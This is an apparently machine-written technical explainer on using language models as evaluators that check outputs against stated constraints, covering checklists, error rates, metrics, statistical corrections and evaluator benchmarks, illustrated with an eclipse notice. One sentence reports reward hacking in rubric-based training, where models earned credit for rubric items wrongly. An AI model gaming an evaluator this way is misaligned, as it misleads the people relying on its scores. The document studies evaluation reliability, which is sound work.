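# Checking Generated Outputs Against Explicit Requirements With Model-Based Evaluators

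## What it means to check an output against stated requirements

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The request often states requirements, such as a length, a format, a tone or a fact to include. Checking an output means deciding whether it meets those requirements. A person can check one email, but developers who handle thousands of outputs, or who want to measure how well a model follows instructions, use software. Since 2023, that software has often relied on a second language model.

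A *constraint* is one requirement stated in a request, which an output either meets or violates. A request's *specification* is the full set of its constraints and the logic that joins them. An *evaluator* is a model-based system that decides whether an output meets a specification. The simplest kind is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to assess an output by reading it, without tools. A *tool-using evaluator* can also run code, search the web or call other software before it decides.

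Suppose a town council in southern Spain asks a model to write a public notice about the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027. The notice must be 150 words long, contain exactly three bullet points, use a polite tone, give the correct date of the eclipse, and leave out the word "free", since the council cannot promise anyone viewing glasses. The output has to meet all five constraints.

A program, called a *code check*, can check the length, the bullets and the banned word. People write code checks in advance or a model writes them on the spot, and a given check returns the same result every time it runs on the same text. Judging politeness requires understanding what the text means, and two careful readers may disagree about a curt sentence. Checking the date requires information from outside the text. The notice is courteous and "12 August 2027" is a well-formed date, but the date is wrong.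 An earlier total eclipse crossed northern Spain on 12 August 2026, so a model could easily confuse the two. To catch the error, an evaluator needs an almanac, a search engine, or a model that learned the right date in training.

Evaluators often check factual constraints by reading alone. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used code to check the format, vocabulary and sentence structure of generated marketing texts and gave the remaining constraints to an LLM judge. These included tone and the requirement that product names, features and prices be "accurate and up-to-date". A judge that only reads can compare a price with the product description in the prompt, but it can't tell whether the price has since changed.

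The line between requirements that code can check and those that need a reader is also less clear than the eclipse notice suggests. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) wanted a program to be able to check every constraint in *CAPITU*, their set of instruction-following tests in Brazilian Portuguese, so they left out "use formal register" and "avoid clichés". Any list of clichés is incomplete, and a text with an unlisted one would pass. Code can also make mistakes on the constraints they kept. Their check for diminutives accepts any word that ends in *-inho*, so it counts *vinho*, the ordinary word for wine. Other constraints seem to require only counting, but a program still can't check them reliably. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten titles of at most eight words each. Counting the words is trivial, but the code must first work out which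 parts of the response are titles.

### The five steps of a check

An evaluator has to list the constraints, decide how to test each one, run the tests, combine the verdicts and report the result. An LLM judge may do all of this in a single reply, which makes its mistakes hard to trace. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator called NSVIF that does the steps separately, ran it on 820 outputs with known verdicts, and investigated why the failures occurred.

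The list of constraints, often written as yes/no questions, is a *checklist*. A *rubric* is a checklist whose items may carry weights and may go beyond what the request states. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives its rules weights of 3, 2 or 1 according to whether they use "must", "should" or "may". Small errors in the list can change the verdict. If "exactly three bullet points" becomes "Does the notice have three bullet points?", a notice with four may pass. If the date item becomes "Does the notice give a date?", a notice with the wrong date will pass. Each of these would be a *false pass*, a violated constraint that the evaluator marks as met. An evaluator can also invent a constraint, for instance that the notice must warn about eye damage, and then reject a notice that did everything the council asked. A *false fail*, a met constraint that the evaluator marks as violated,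 can also cause a correct output to be rejected. When NSVIF ran on the model GPT-4.1, it wrongly rejected 18 outputs, one of them because of an invented constraint. The smaller GPT-4o-mini identified every constraint correctly in 734 of the 820 instructions, so the check started from a faulty list in the other 86.

Sometimes no output can pass because the requirements contradict each other. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a published test case that required the model to repeat a sentence word for word, commas included, and also to avoid commas. Carefully listing the requirements would reveal this conflict before any test runs.

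Next the evaluator chooses a test for each item. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 instructions, often by using code to check a requirement about meaning. Asked to check that a text was about education, it wrote a program that looked for the word "education". Testing the eclipse notice for politeness by searching for "please" would be the same mistake, since "Please stop asking us for glasses" would pass. The opposite mistake is to have a model judge the word count instead of using code.

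Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate word counts instead of counting, and *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o judge inflated scores on countable instructions compared with code. Later experiments show that running code removes much of this error, but it introduces others. A program that splits the notice at every space will count the three asterisks that mark the bullets as words, so a correct notice of 150 words comes out at 153. A search for the letters "free" rejects "freeway", and a search for the whole word in lower case misses "FREE". NSVIF wrongly accepted 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 had altered the text each time while passing it to the checking program, so the program tested a corrected copy. The test for the date can also fail if the search turns up a page about the 2026 eclipse.

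The evaluator then has to combine the verdicts on individual constraints. The council's five constraints are joined by "and", so one violation fails the notice. Wen and colleagues distinguish single constraints, constraints joined by "and", chains (do one task, then another, each with its own constraints) and selections, where the constraints that apply depend on a condition. If the council had written "if the viewing site is outdoors, say what happens in bad weather", a notice for an indoor event could leave out the weather and still comply. A checklist with only the question "Does the notice say what happens in bad weather?" would fail it. NSVIF uses a model to translate the request into a logical formula, and a solver, a program that works out whether the formula holds, for the last inference. The solver doesn't make logical errors, but GPT-4.1 occasionally wrote the wrong formula.

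The last step is to report the result. An evaluator can return only "fail", or it can name the violated constraint and give the evidence, such as "gives 12 August; the eclipse is on 2 August". Su and colleagues tried both on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. With the violation named, the model produced an acceptable output in fewer than five attempts every time. With only "fail" and up to fifteen attempts, it never succeeded on three of the nine and needed eleven attempts on another; the other five took fewer than three. The sample is small, and the evaluator itself decided when an output counted as fixed. Still, the difference is easy to explain, because a model given only "fail" may rewrite the bullets and leave the wrong date unchanged.

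### Three starting points, 2023 to 2024

Current evaluators build on work published over about eight months, beginning in June 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made the LLM judge a standard tool. The team wrote 80 two-part questions and had GPT-4 assess the answers in one of three ways: choosing the better of two, scoring a single answer out of ten, or grading against a reference solution. The first two are *overall scoring*, meaning they produce one preference or one score for the whole response. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on the better answer in 85% of cases, and pairs of humans agreed in 81%.

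Those figures concern preference. Two people and a judge may all prefer a warm, fluent eclipse notice that has the wrong date, so their agreement doesn't show whether the date is correct. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number. Some of their questions contained plain constraints, such as "Start every sentence with the letter A", and violations counted toward that same number. If the council's notice scores 8 out of 10, the official still has to find out why it lost two points.

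*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, November 2023) took the opposite approach. Its benchmark, IFEval, includes only constraints that a simple program can test, so it uses no judge. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including word counts, an exact number of bullet points and forbidden words. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts.

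Zhou and colleagues scored each response twice because their checks could err. For the strict score, they checked the response as written. If the request is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks break the match and the response wrongly fails. For the loose score, they therefore checked eight versions of the response, with and without the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepted the response if any version passed. This prevents the false fail in the example, but it can also pass a response that breaks a requirement, such as a notice that meets its length limit only after its first line is removed.

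IFEval also shows how much a code check depends on the wording of the request. Its length instructions specify "at least", "around" or "at most" a number of words. The council's "150-word notice" matches none of these, so someone has to choose a tolerance, which determines whether 153 words is a violation. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares phrasings such as "exactly eight words" and "not more or fewer than eight words", which share one target and one checker, and finds that the phrasing alone can also change whether a model complies. A pass rate measured with one template therefore partly reflects how that template is worded.

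Models have since become very good at following constraints that code can check. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the 59 types of instruction that Bonás and colleagues tested, so the harder part of checking is now judging whether an output meets the other constraints.

The third starting point, from January 2024, put a separate question to the judge for every requirement. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, had experts break 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary, and it yields eight questions, including "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" One review of two sentences makes the answer no. The answer to each question is a *per-constraint verdict*, and the score is the share of questions with the answer yes, which Qin and colleagues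 call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

$$\mathrm{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the output meets requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise. An eclipse notice with everything right except the date scores 4/5, or 0.8.

The formula pools all requirements before it divides, so instructions with many requirements weigh more than those with few. If a second request is added to the notice, with a single constraint that the model violates, the ratio becomes 4/6, about 0.67. The average of the shares met by each output is 0.4, and the proportion of outputs that meet their whole specification is zero. All three measures are reasonable for different purposes. A council about to print the notice cares about the strictest. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) also used the strictest when it trained a model with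 IFEval's checks, giving a reward of 1 only when an output passed every check.

In a sample of 50 instructions, GPT-4 answered the questions one after another and matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of them. Human raters agreed with each other more closely on such questions than on a single five-point score. The evaluation did not cover truthfulness, and IFEval's programs did not look anything up, so this early work helped less with the date than with the council's other four constraints.

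### Measures of an evaluator's accuracy

Testing the evaluator itself is called *meta-evaluation*. It requires *reference labels*, which are verdicts that the testers treat as correct. These may come from people, a program or a panel of models. Suppose an evaluator has given verdicts on 100 constraints in eclipse notices and, according to the reference labels, 80 were met and 20 were violated.

| | Evaluator marks as met | Evaluator marks as violated |
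|---|---|---|
| Actually met (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Actually violated (20) | 12 | 8 |

The *false-pass rate* is the share of violated constraints that the evaluator marks as met, here 12/20 or 60%. The *false-fail rate* is the share of met constraints that it marks as violated, 4/80 or 5%.

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (76 + 8)/100 = 0.84. This is only slightly better than the 0.80 that a program would score by printing "met" every time.

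*Precision* and *recall* describe one class at a time. For violations, precision is the share of reported violations that are real (8/12, or 0.67), and recall is the share of real violations that the evaluator reports (8/20, or 0.40). If "met" is the class of interest, precision is 76/88, or 0.86, and recall is 76/80, or 0.95. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. Su and colleagues choose "met", so their "false positives" are false passes, whereas in a study of safety violations the term usually means false alarms.

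*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It is 0.50 for violations and 0.90 for met constraints. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of these two scores, 0.70. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns that two different formulas are called macro-F1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

*Balanced accuracy* averages the recall of the two classes, which here gives (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675. The program that always prints "met" gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, balanced accuracy does not change when the test set contains more or fewer violations, as long as the evaluator's two error rates stay the same.

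*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement between two sets of labels, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce if each side kept its own proportions of "met" and "violated":

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example, the evaluator outputs "met" 88 times and the reference labels are "met" 80 times, so $p_e$ = 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.728)/(1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. An evaluator that always outputs "met" gets a kappa of zero. The correction can also be large in practice. When Wen and colleagues had two people label each response in their data, the pairs initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.67. Most constraints were met, and two people who mostly answer "met" will often agree by chance.

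The choice of measure can decide which evaluator looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges tested on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable outputs. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), F1 and macro-F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues want balanced accuracy as the standard for choosing a judge. They also object to kappa, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. That seems right for a word count, but the "truth" about whether a tone is polite is another reader's opinion, so kappa still makes sense there.

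*Kendall's rank correlation* measures how well an evaluator ranks several outputs. It is the number of pairs the evaluator orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four notices make six pairs, so an evaluator that swaps two neighbours and gets the rest right scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The correlation ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. When notices are scored from per-constraint verdicts, they often tie, because a notice with five constraints can only score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Wen and colleagues therefore use a variant, tau-b, which adjusts the denominator for ties.

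## What calculation alone shows about errors in checking

An evaluator that is usually right about single constraints can still be unreliable when it judges whole outputs, picks the best of many outputs, or estimates a model's pass rate. We can use its error rates to calculate how unreliable it is at these tasks. The simplest calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one constraint doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

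### From one constraint to a whole output

If a specification requires an output to meet all $n$ constraints, and an evaluator wrongly fails each met constraint independently at rate $f$, an output that meets them all passes with probability $(1-f)^n$. For $f$ = 0.03 and $n$ = 10, that is about 0.74, so an evaluator that is right about 97% of met constraints rejects about a quarter of the outputs that meet all 10.

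An evaluator is more likely to fail a perfect output when the specification has more criteria. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that follow long instructions, has 3 to 27 criteria per task and counts a task as done only if all of them pass. Its checks are programs, which may err far less often than 3% of the time. An evaluator that wrongly failed 3% of the criteria an output met would pass a perfect output on the 27-criterion task with probability 0.44. To pass 95% of perfect outputs on that task, it would need a false-fail rate below 0.2% per criterion.

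Suppose the output violates one of its $n$ constraints. Let $m$ be the false-pass rate and $f$ the false-fail rate for each constraint. The output passes if the evaluator misses the violation and makes no mistake on the other constraints, which has probability $m(1-f)^{n-1}$. For $m$ = 0.3, $f$ = 0.03 and $n$ = 10, that is about 0.23. It is lower than 0.3 only because some bad outputs fail for the wrong reason. In about 9% of rejections, the evaluator has missed the real violation and flagged only constraints that the output met. The verdict is still correct, but a model that uses this feedback to revise its output will try to fix constraints it had already met.

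One way to reduce false fails is to allow a single failed item, as *HANDBOOK.md* does in a secondary score. With the same rates, this raises a perfect output's chance of passing from 74% to 97%, but it also raises the chance for an output with one real violation from 23% to 82%.

These results depend on the rates of false passes and false fails separately, and a combined measure such as F1 can hide changes in them. When *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) swapped the model inside one evaluator, false passes fell by 92 per run and false fails rose by 155, with no clear change in F1.

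Assuming that errors are independent is fairly pessimistic for perfect outputs. A 3% false-fail rate on each of ten constraints would fail 30% of perfect outputs if no output had more than one error, but only 3% if the errors always fell on the same outputs. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, since a notice with an odd layout may cause errors in several checks at once. Overlapping constraints also cause clustering. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes rubrics in which one early error spreads to later criteria and multiplies the penalty. This does little harm when one failed constraint is enough to fail the output, but it distorts a score based on the share of constraints met.

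### Selection and the value of a pass

The share of passed outputs that comply also depends on how many of all the outputs comply. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 eclipse notices, of which 100 comply with the whole specification. The evaluator passes 95% of compliant notices and 10% of the others, so it passes 95 good notices and 90 bad ones, and only 51% of the notices it passes comply. If 500 of the 1,000 had complied, the figure would be 90% with the same evaluator. For the weak model, halving the false passes would raise the 51% to 68%, while eliminating every false fail would raise it only to 53%.

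Developers often ask a model for several outputs and submit one that the evaluator accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the submitted output is correct if the choice among accepted outputs is random:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $a$ is the probability that an output complies and passes, and $s$ is the probability that it passes, whether or not it complies. For the weak model, $a$ = 0.095 and $s$ = 0.185. The part in brackets is the probability that at least one output passes, which rises towards 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of passed outputs that comply, and it does not depend on $N$.

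| Notices written | At least one complies | The submitted notice complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |

Real systems show the same gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the success rate levelled off before 100 samples with either voting or scoring by a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs), while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising. In Iyengar's data from a mathematics benchmark, that share reaches 98% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but choosing the most common answer succeeds only about 43% of the time.

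Requests also differ in difficulty, which makes late passes less trustworthy than early ones. Suppose a model complies with an easy request half the time and with a hard one 1% of the time. The evaluator above accepts an output after about two attempts at the easy request, and 90% of those accepted outputs comply. For the hard request, it accepts one after about nine attempts, and 9% comply. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves more generally that, among problems where about one output in $N$ passes, the expected share of false passes rises with $N$.

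Errors in checking can make further attempts harmful. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much fuller set of tests to find the false passes. Weaker models produced more of them. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If a bug does more harm than a correct program does good, the best number for a weak model can be zero.

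Picking the highest-scoring output also concentrates errors, because overrated outputs are more likely to come top. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The errors average zero over all outputs, but in the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, the error averages about 1.8 standard deviations in the output's favour. That output's true quality also averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.5 for the output a perfect evaluator would pick.

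Iyengar shows that, as the number of outputs grows, success under this rule depends only on how many of the very highest-scoring outputs are correct. An evaluator's average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well it selects outputs. Training a model against an evaluator repeats this selection many times, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 53,447 wrongly credited rubric items in four training runs.

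### Correcting a measured pass rate

For a model's overall pass rate, errors on single outputs matter less, because it is possible to estimate their total effect and subtract it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked this out for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let $p$ be the true share of outputs that comply and $q$ the share that the evaluator passes. The evaluator's *sensitivity*, $se$, is the share of compliant outputs that it passes, or one minus its false-fail rate. Its *specificity*, $sp$, is the share of violating outputs that it rejects, or one minus its false-pass rate. The outputs it passes are either compliant or false passes, so

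$$q = p \cdot se + (1-p)(1-sp), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

The weak model's notices had a measured pass rate of 0.185. With $se$ = 0.95 and $sp$ = 0.90, the correction gives (0.185 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.085/0.85, or 0.10, which is the true share.

For this evaluator, the raw rate overstates compliance when fewer than two thirds of outputs comply and understates it when more do. A model that really complies 90% of the time would score 86.5%. The size of the correction also depends on the raw rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. At those rates, the formula lowers a raw figure of 6% to 3.3% but leaves one of 20% unchanged.

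In practice people have to estimate $se$ and $sp$ from labelled outputs, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. Its basis is this approximate variance, for $N$ outputs that only the evaluator has checked, and $n_c$ compliant and $n_v$ violating outputs with human labels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(se+sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\, sp(1-sp)}{n_v} + \frac{p^2\, se(1-se)}{n_c}\right]$$

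With 1,000 notices and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate of 10% has a 95% interval of about ±6.9 percentage points. Checking a million notices instead would shrink that only to ±6.2, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few labels. Most of the uncertainty is in the specificity estimate, since most notices violate something. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would narrow the interval to ±5.6 by assigning about 170 of the 200 to violating notices. In their simulations, intervals of this type contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals computed from raw verdicts almost never did.

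The correction can give impossible results when the labelled sample is small. If people label only ten violating notices and the evaluator passes two of them, the estimated specificity is 0.80 and the corrected share of compliant notices is −2%. When the true false-pass rate is 10%, a sample of ten will contain two or more false passes about a quarter of the time. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

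A weak evaluator makes the estimate unreliable even with many labels. The denominator $se + sp - 1$, known as Youden's J, approaches zero as the evaluator approaches guessing, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the other numbers. An evaluator that never catches a certain type of violation reports none whether the violation is rare or common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that missed most failures in transaction agents and concluded that a near-zero failure rate from it was uninformative.

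Comparing models is riskier still, because an evaluator may make different errors on each. Suppose models A and B both comply half the time, but B writes so smoothly that the evaluator catches only 70% of its violating notices, against 90% of A's. The raw pass rates are 52.5% for A and 62.5% for B. If the developers correct both with the error rates measured on A, they get 50% and 62%. The correction increases the apparent gap from 10 points to about 12, even though the models comply equally often.

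*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

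Fiedler wants evaluations to report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, along with the difference in J between the models being compared. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was compatible with zero, but Gemma still came out behind after the shared correction.

A change in the share of compliant outputs does not bias the Rogan–Gladen estimate as long as the evaluator's two error rates stay the same. When *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the mix of its labelled data, the estimate's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own, more precise method was off by as much as 0.14.

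### Combining human labels with model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference gives a corrected rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for any science in which predictions are much easier to obtain than measurements. The method averages the predictions over a large sample, then subtracts the average prediction error measured on a small labelled sample.

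Suppose the evaluator passes 18.5% of 2,000 notices. People label another 200, chosen at random, and pass 25 of them (12.5%). The evaluator passes 44 of the same 200 (22%), so its pass rate there is 9.5 points too high, and the corrected estimate of the pass rate for the 2,000 is 18.5 − 9.5 = 9.0%. This is lower than the 12.5% from human labels alone because the evaluator passed more of the labelled sample (22%) than of the 2,000 (18.5%), so the sample probably contained unusually many good notices.

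The interval depends mainly on how often the evaluator and the people disagree. If the 44 passes include 20 false ones, and the evaluator wrongly fails one notice, it comes to ±4.6 points. Human labels alone also give ±4.6, so the 2,000 extra verdicts have gained nothing. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight $\lambda$ that limits how much the evaluator contributes:

$$\hat p = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar v_{\text{new}} - \bar v_{\text{lab}})$$

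Here $\bar h$ is the share of outputs that people pass in the labelled sample, $\bar v_{\text{lab}}$ is the share that the evaluator passes in the same sample, and $\bar v_{\text{new}}$ is the share it passes among the unlabelled outputs. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.49, which produces an estimate of 10.8% ± 3.5. People would have to label about 340 notices to get that precision without the evaluator.

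The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the ones under study. Lee and colleagues show that the original method becomes biased if the share of compliant outputs differs between the labelled outputs and those under study. A new model generally needs new labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume the sampling is fixed in advance, and extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

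Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much labelling any such method can save. With random sampling and yes/no verdicts, the evaluator's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.46, so even unlimited verdicts would make 200 labels worth no more than about 370.

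Dorner and colleagues also proved that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the evaluator is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, so the evaluator can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of two. For example, if a model complies 90% of the time and the evaluator is right 85% of the time, the evaluator makes more errors than there are violations. High agreement with the labels is not enough by itself, because a program that always prints "met" would agree with 90% of the labels here without reducing the number needed. On two benchmarks, they found reductions above a factor of two only when strong judges assessed a much weaker model.

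The Rogan–Gladen correction can waste labels. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of labels to measure the judge's error rates with using them to grade the model's outputs directly. Under their condition for the judge to help, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85%. At 90%, it helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is safer because, with the best weight, it is never less precise than the human labels alone.

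### Whether checking is easier than producing

Dorner and colleagues' limit is less strict when judging an output is much easier than producing it. An evaluator that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to twenty. Many evaluation systems rely on judging being easier than producing, but whether it is depends on the constraint being checked.

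A simple program can check for a forbidden letter without error. If the council wanted its notice written without the letter "e", the writer would have to avoid "the", "people" and "eclipse", but one line of code could check the result. A computer can also check formal proofs, which are written in a language it can verify. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker produces no false passes, so extra attempts keep helping for as long as the model can find a proof.

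The writer of a proof in ordinary prose needs only one valid argument, but the checker has to rule out an error in every step, and a wrong proof can look very much like a right one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) had a model judge solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, 16 times each. The researchers wanted to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, so they set the rejection threshold using 100 other solutions known to be valid. The model rejected at least two of those all 16 times, which left no usable threshold, and the method caught none of the 58 invalid solutions in the test. A second method had the model propose specific errors and then vote on whether each one was real. It caught 45 of the 58 and rejected two of 50 valid solutions, which suggests that confirming an alleged error is much easier than certifying that there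 is none.

The requirement "Every statement in the notice must be true" is hard to check for the same reason. A writer can leave out anything doubtful, but the checker has to look up whatever remains.

### Votes from judges that share errors

The proof experiment also shows that adding judges may only repeat a mistake. If nine judges each miss 30% of violations independently, a majority vote misses only 10%. But suppose a quarter of the violations are subtle, and each judge independently misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge still misses 30% overall, but the majority vote misses 25%, because it catches nearly all of the other violations and almost none of the subtle ones.

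Majority voting can do worse than a single judge. If half the violations are obvious to every judge and each judge independently misses the other half 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine judges misses 37% of all violations, while a single judge misses 30%. Iyengar shows that, over long runs of attempts, voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct exactly when it multiplies false passes by more than it multiplies correct passes. This condition held on one mathematics benchmark, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

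A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation $\bar\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this calculation to nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, but on a second dataset the best member scored 6.5 points higher than the panel. Many of these items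 also divide human readers, so the results are weak evidence about constraints with a clear answer, though Kohli found a similar overlap on a test of preferences between responses.

Shared errors also make confidence intervals too narrow. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of about 2.85, so the confidence interval should have been about 1.7 times as wide. Shared errors affect meta-evaluation too when the reference labels come from a panel of models, because an evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the panel will be scored as correct.

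## Tests of evaluators against labelled verdicts

The calculations so far used assumed error rates for the evaluator. To measure those rates, researchers need outputs that already have a trusted verdict on every constraint. Several sets of such outputs appeared in 2026. People labelled most of them, and a panel of models labelled one.

### Missed violations

IF-RewardBench has the most responses of these tests. Wen and colleagues started with about 24,600 instructions, some taken from existing benchmarks and real requests and others written by a model. They discarded instructions that were too simple, ambiguous or self-contradictory, had a model draft a checklist for most of the rest, and corrected the checklists by hand. One of 16 models then wrote eight responses to each instruction. The final set has 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, which have an average of 5.4 constraints each. About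 half of the instructions include earlier turns of a conversation or a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything.

Some instructions came with a checking program, and its verdict became the label. For the others, two of 22 trained annotators independently labelled each response, and an inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining responses. According to these labels, the responses met 74.6% of their constraints. A separate group of people did the same task as the model judges to provide a human score for comparison.

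Gemini 3 Pro was the best model judge, with an F1 of 0.909 on met constraints and 0.681 on violated ones. People scored 0.923 and 0.744, so the model was close to them at recognising compliance and further behind at recognising violations. Weaker judges had a wider gap between the two scores. GPT-5.1 scored 0.887 and 0.610, and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.801 and 0.151.

Part of this gap arises because F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. With 74.6% of constraints met, an evaluator that got 10% of each class wrong would have an F1 of 0.93 on met constraints and 0.82 on violated ones, a gap about half the size of Gemini 3 Pro's. If Gemini 3 Pro's two scores came from one pooled set of verdicts, they would imply a false-fail rate of about 5% and a false-pass rate of about 40%. The same calculation for people gives rates of about 5% and 32%. These rates are rough, since Wen and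 colleagues averaged F1 over instructions, but they suggest that careful readers also miss many violations.

The errors also affect rankings. When Wen and colleagues ranked responses by the share of constraints the judge marked as met, Gemini 3 Pro reached a rank correlation of 0.609 with the human labels, compared with 0.755 for people. The effect on selection was smaller. When several judges each picked the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B's picks met 80.7% of their constraints, and those of the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash met 85.1%.

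*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels "yes", "partial" and "no". Its 141 instructions come from two earlier benchmarks, including InFoBench. A small model answered them, because a strong one would have left too few violations to test. People then labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no".

Lee, Koh and colleagues tested eleven judge configurations on 653 constraints. Some configurations were the same model with and without *reasoning*, in which a model works through the problem at length before it answers. A program that always printed "yes" would be right on 555 of the constraints, an accuracy of 0.85. Eight of the eleven configurations were less accurate than this. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.858, which is five more correct verdicts than the program.

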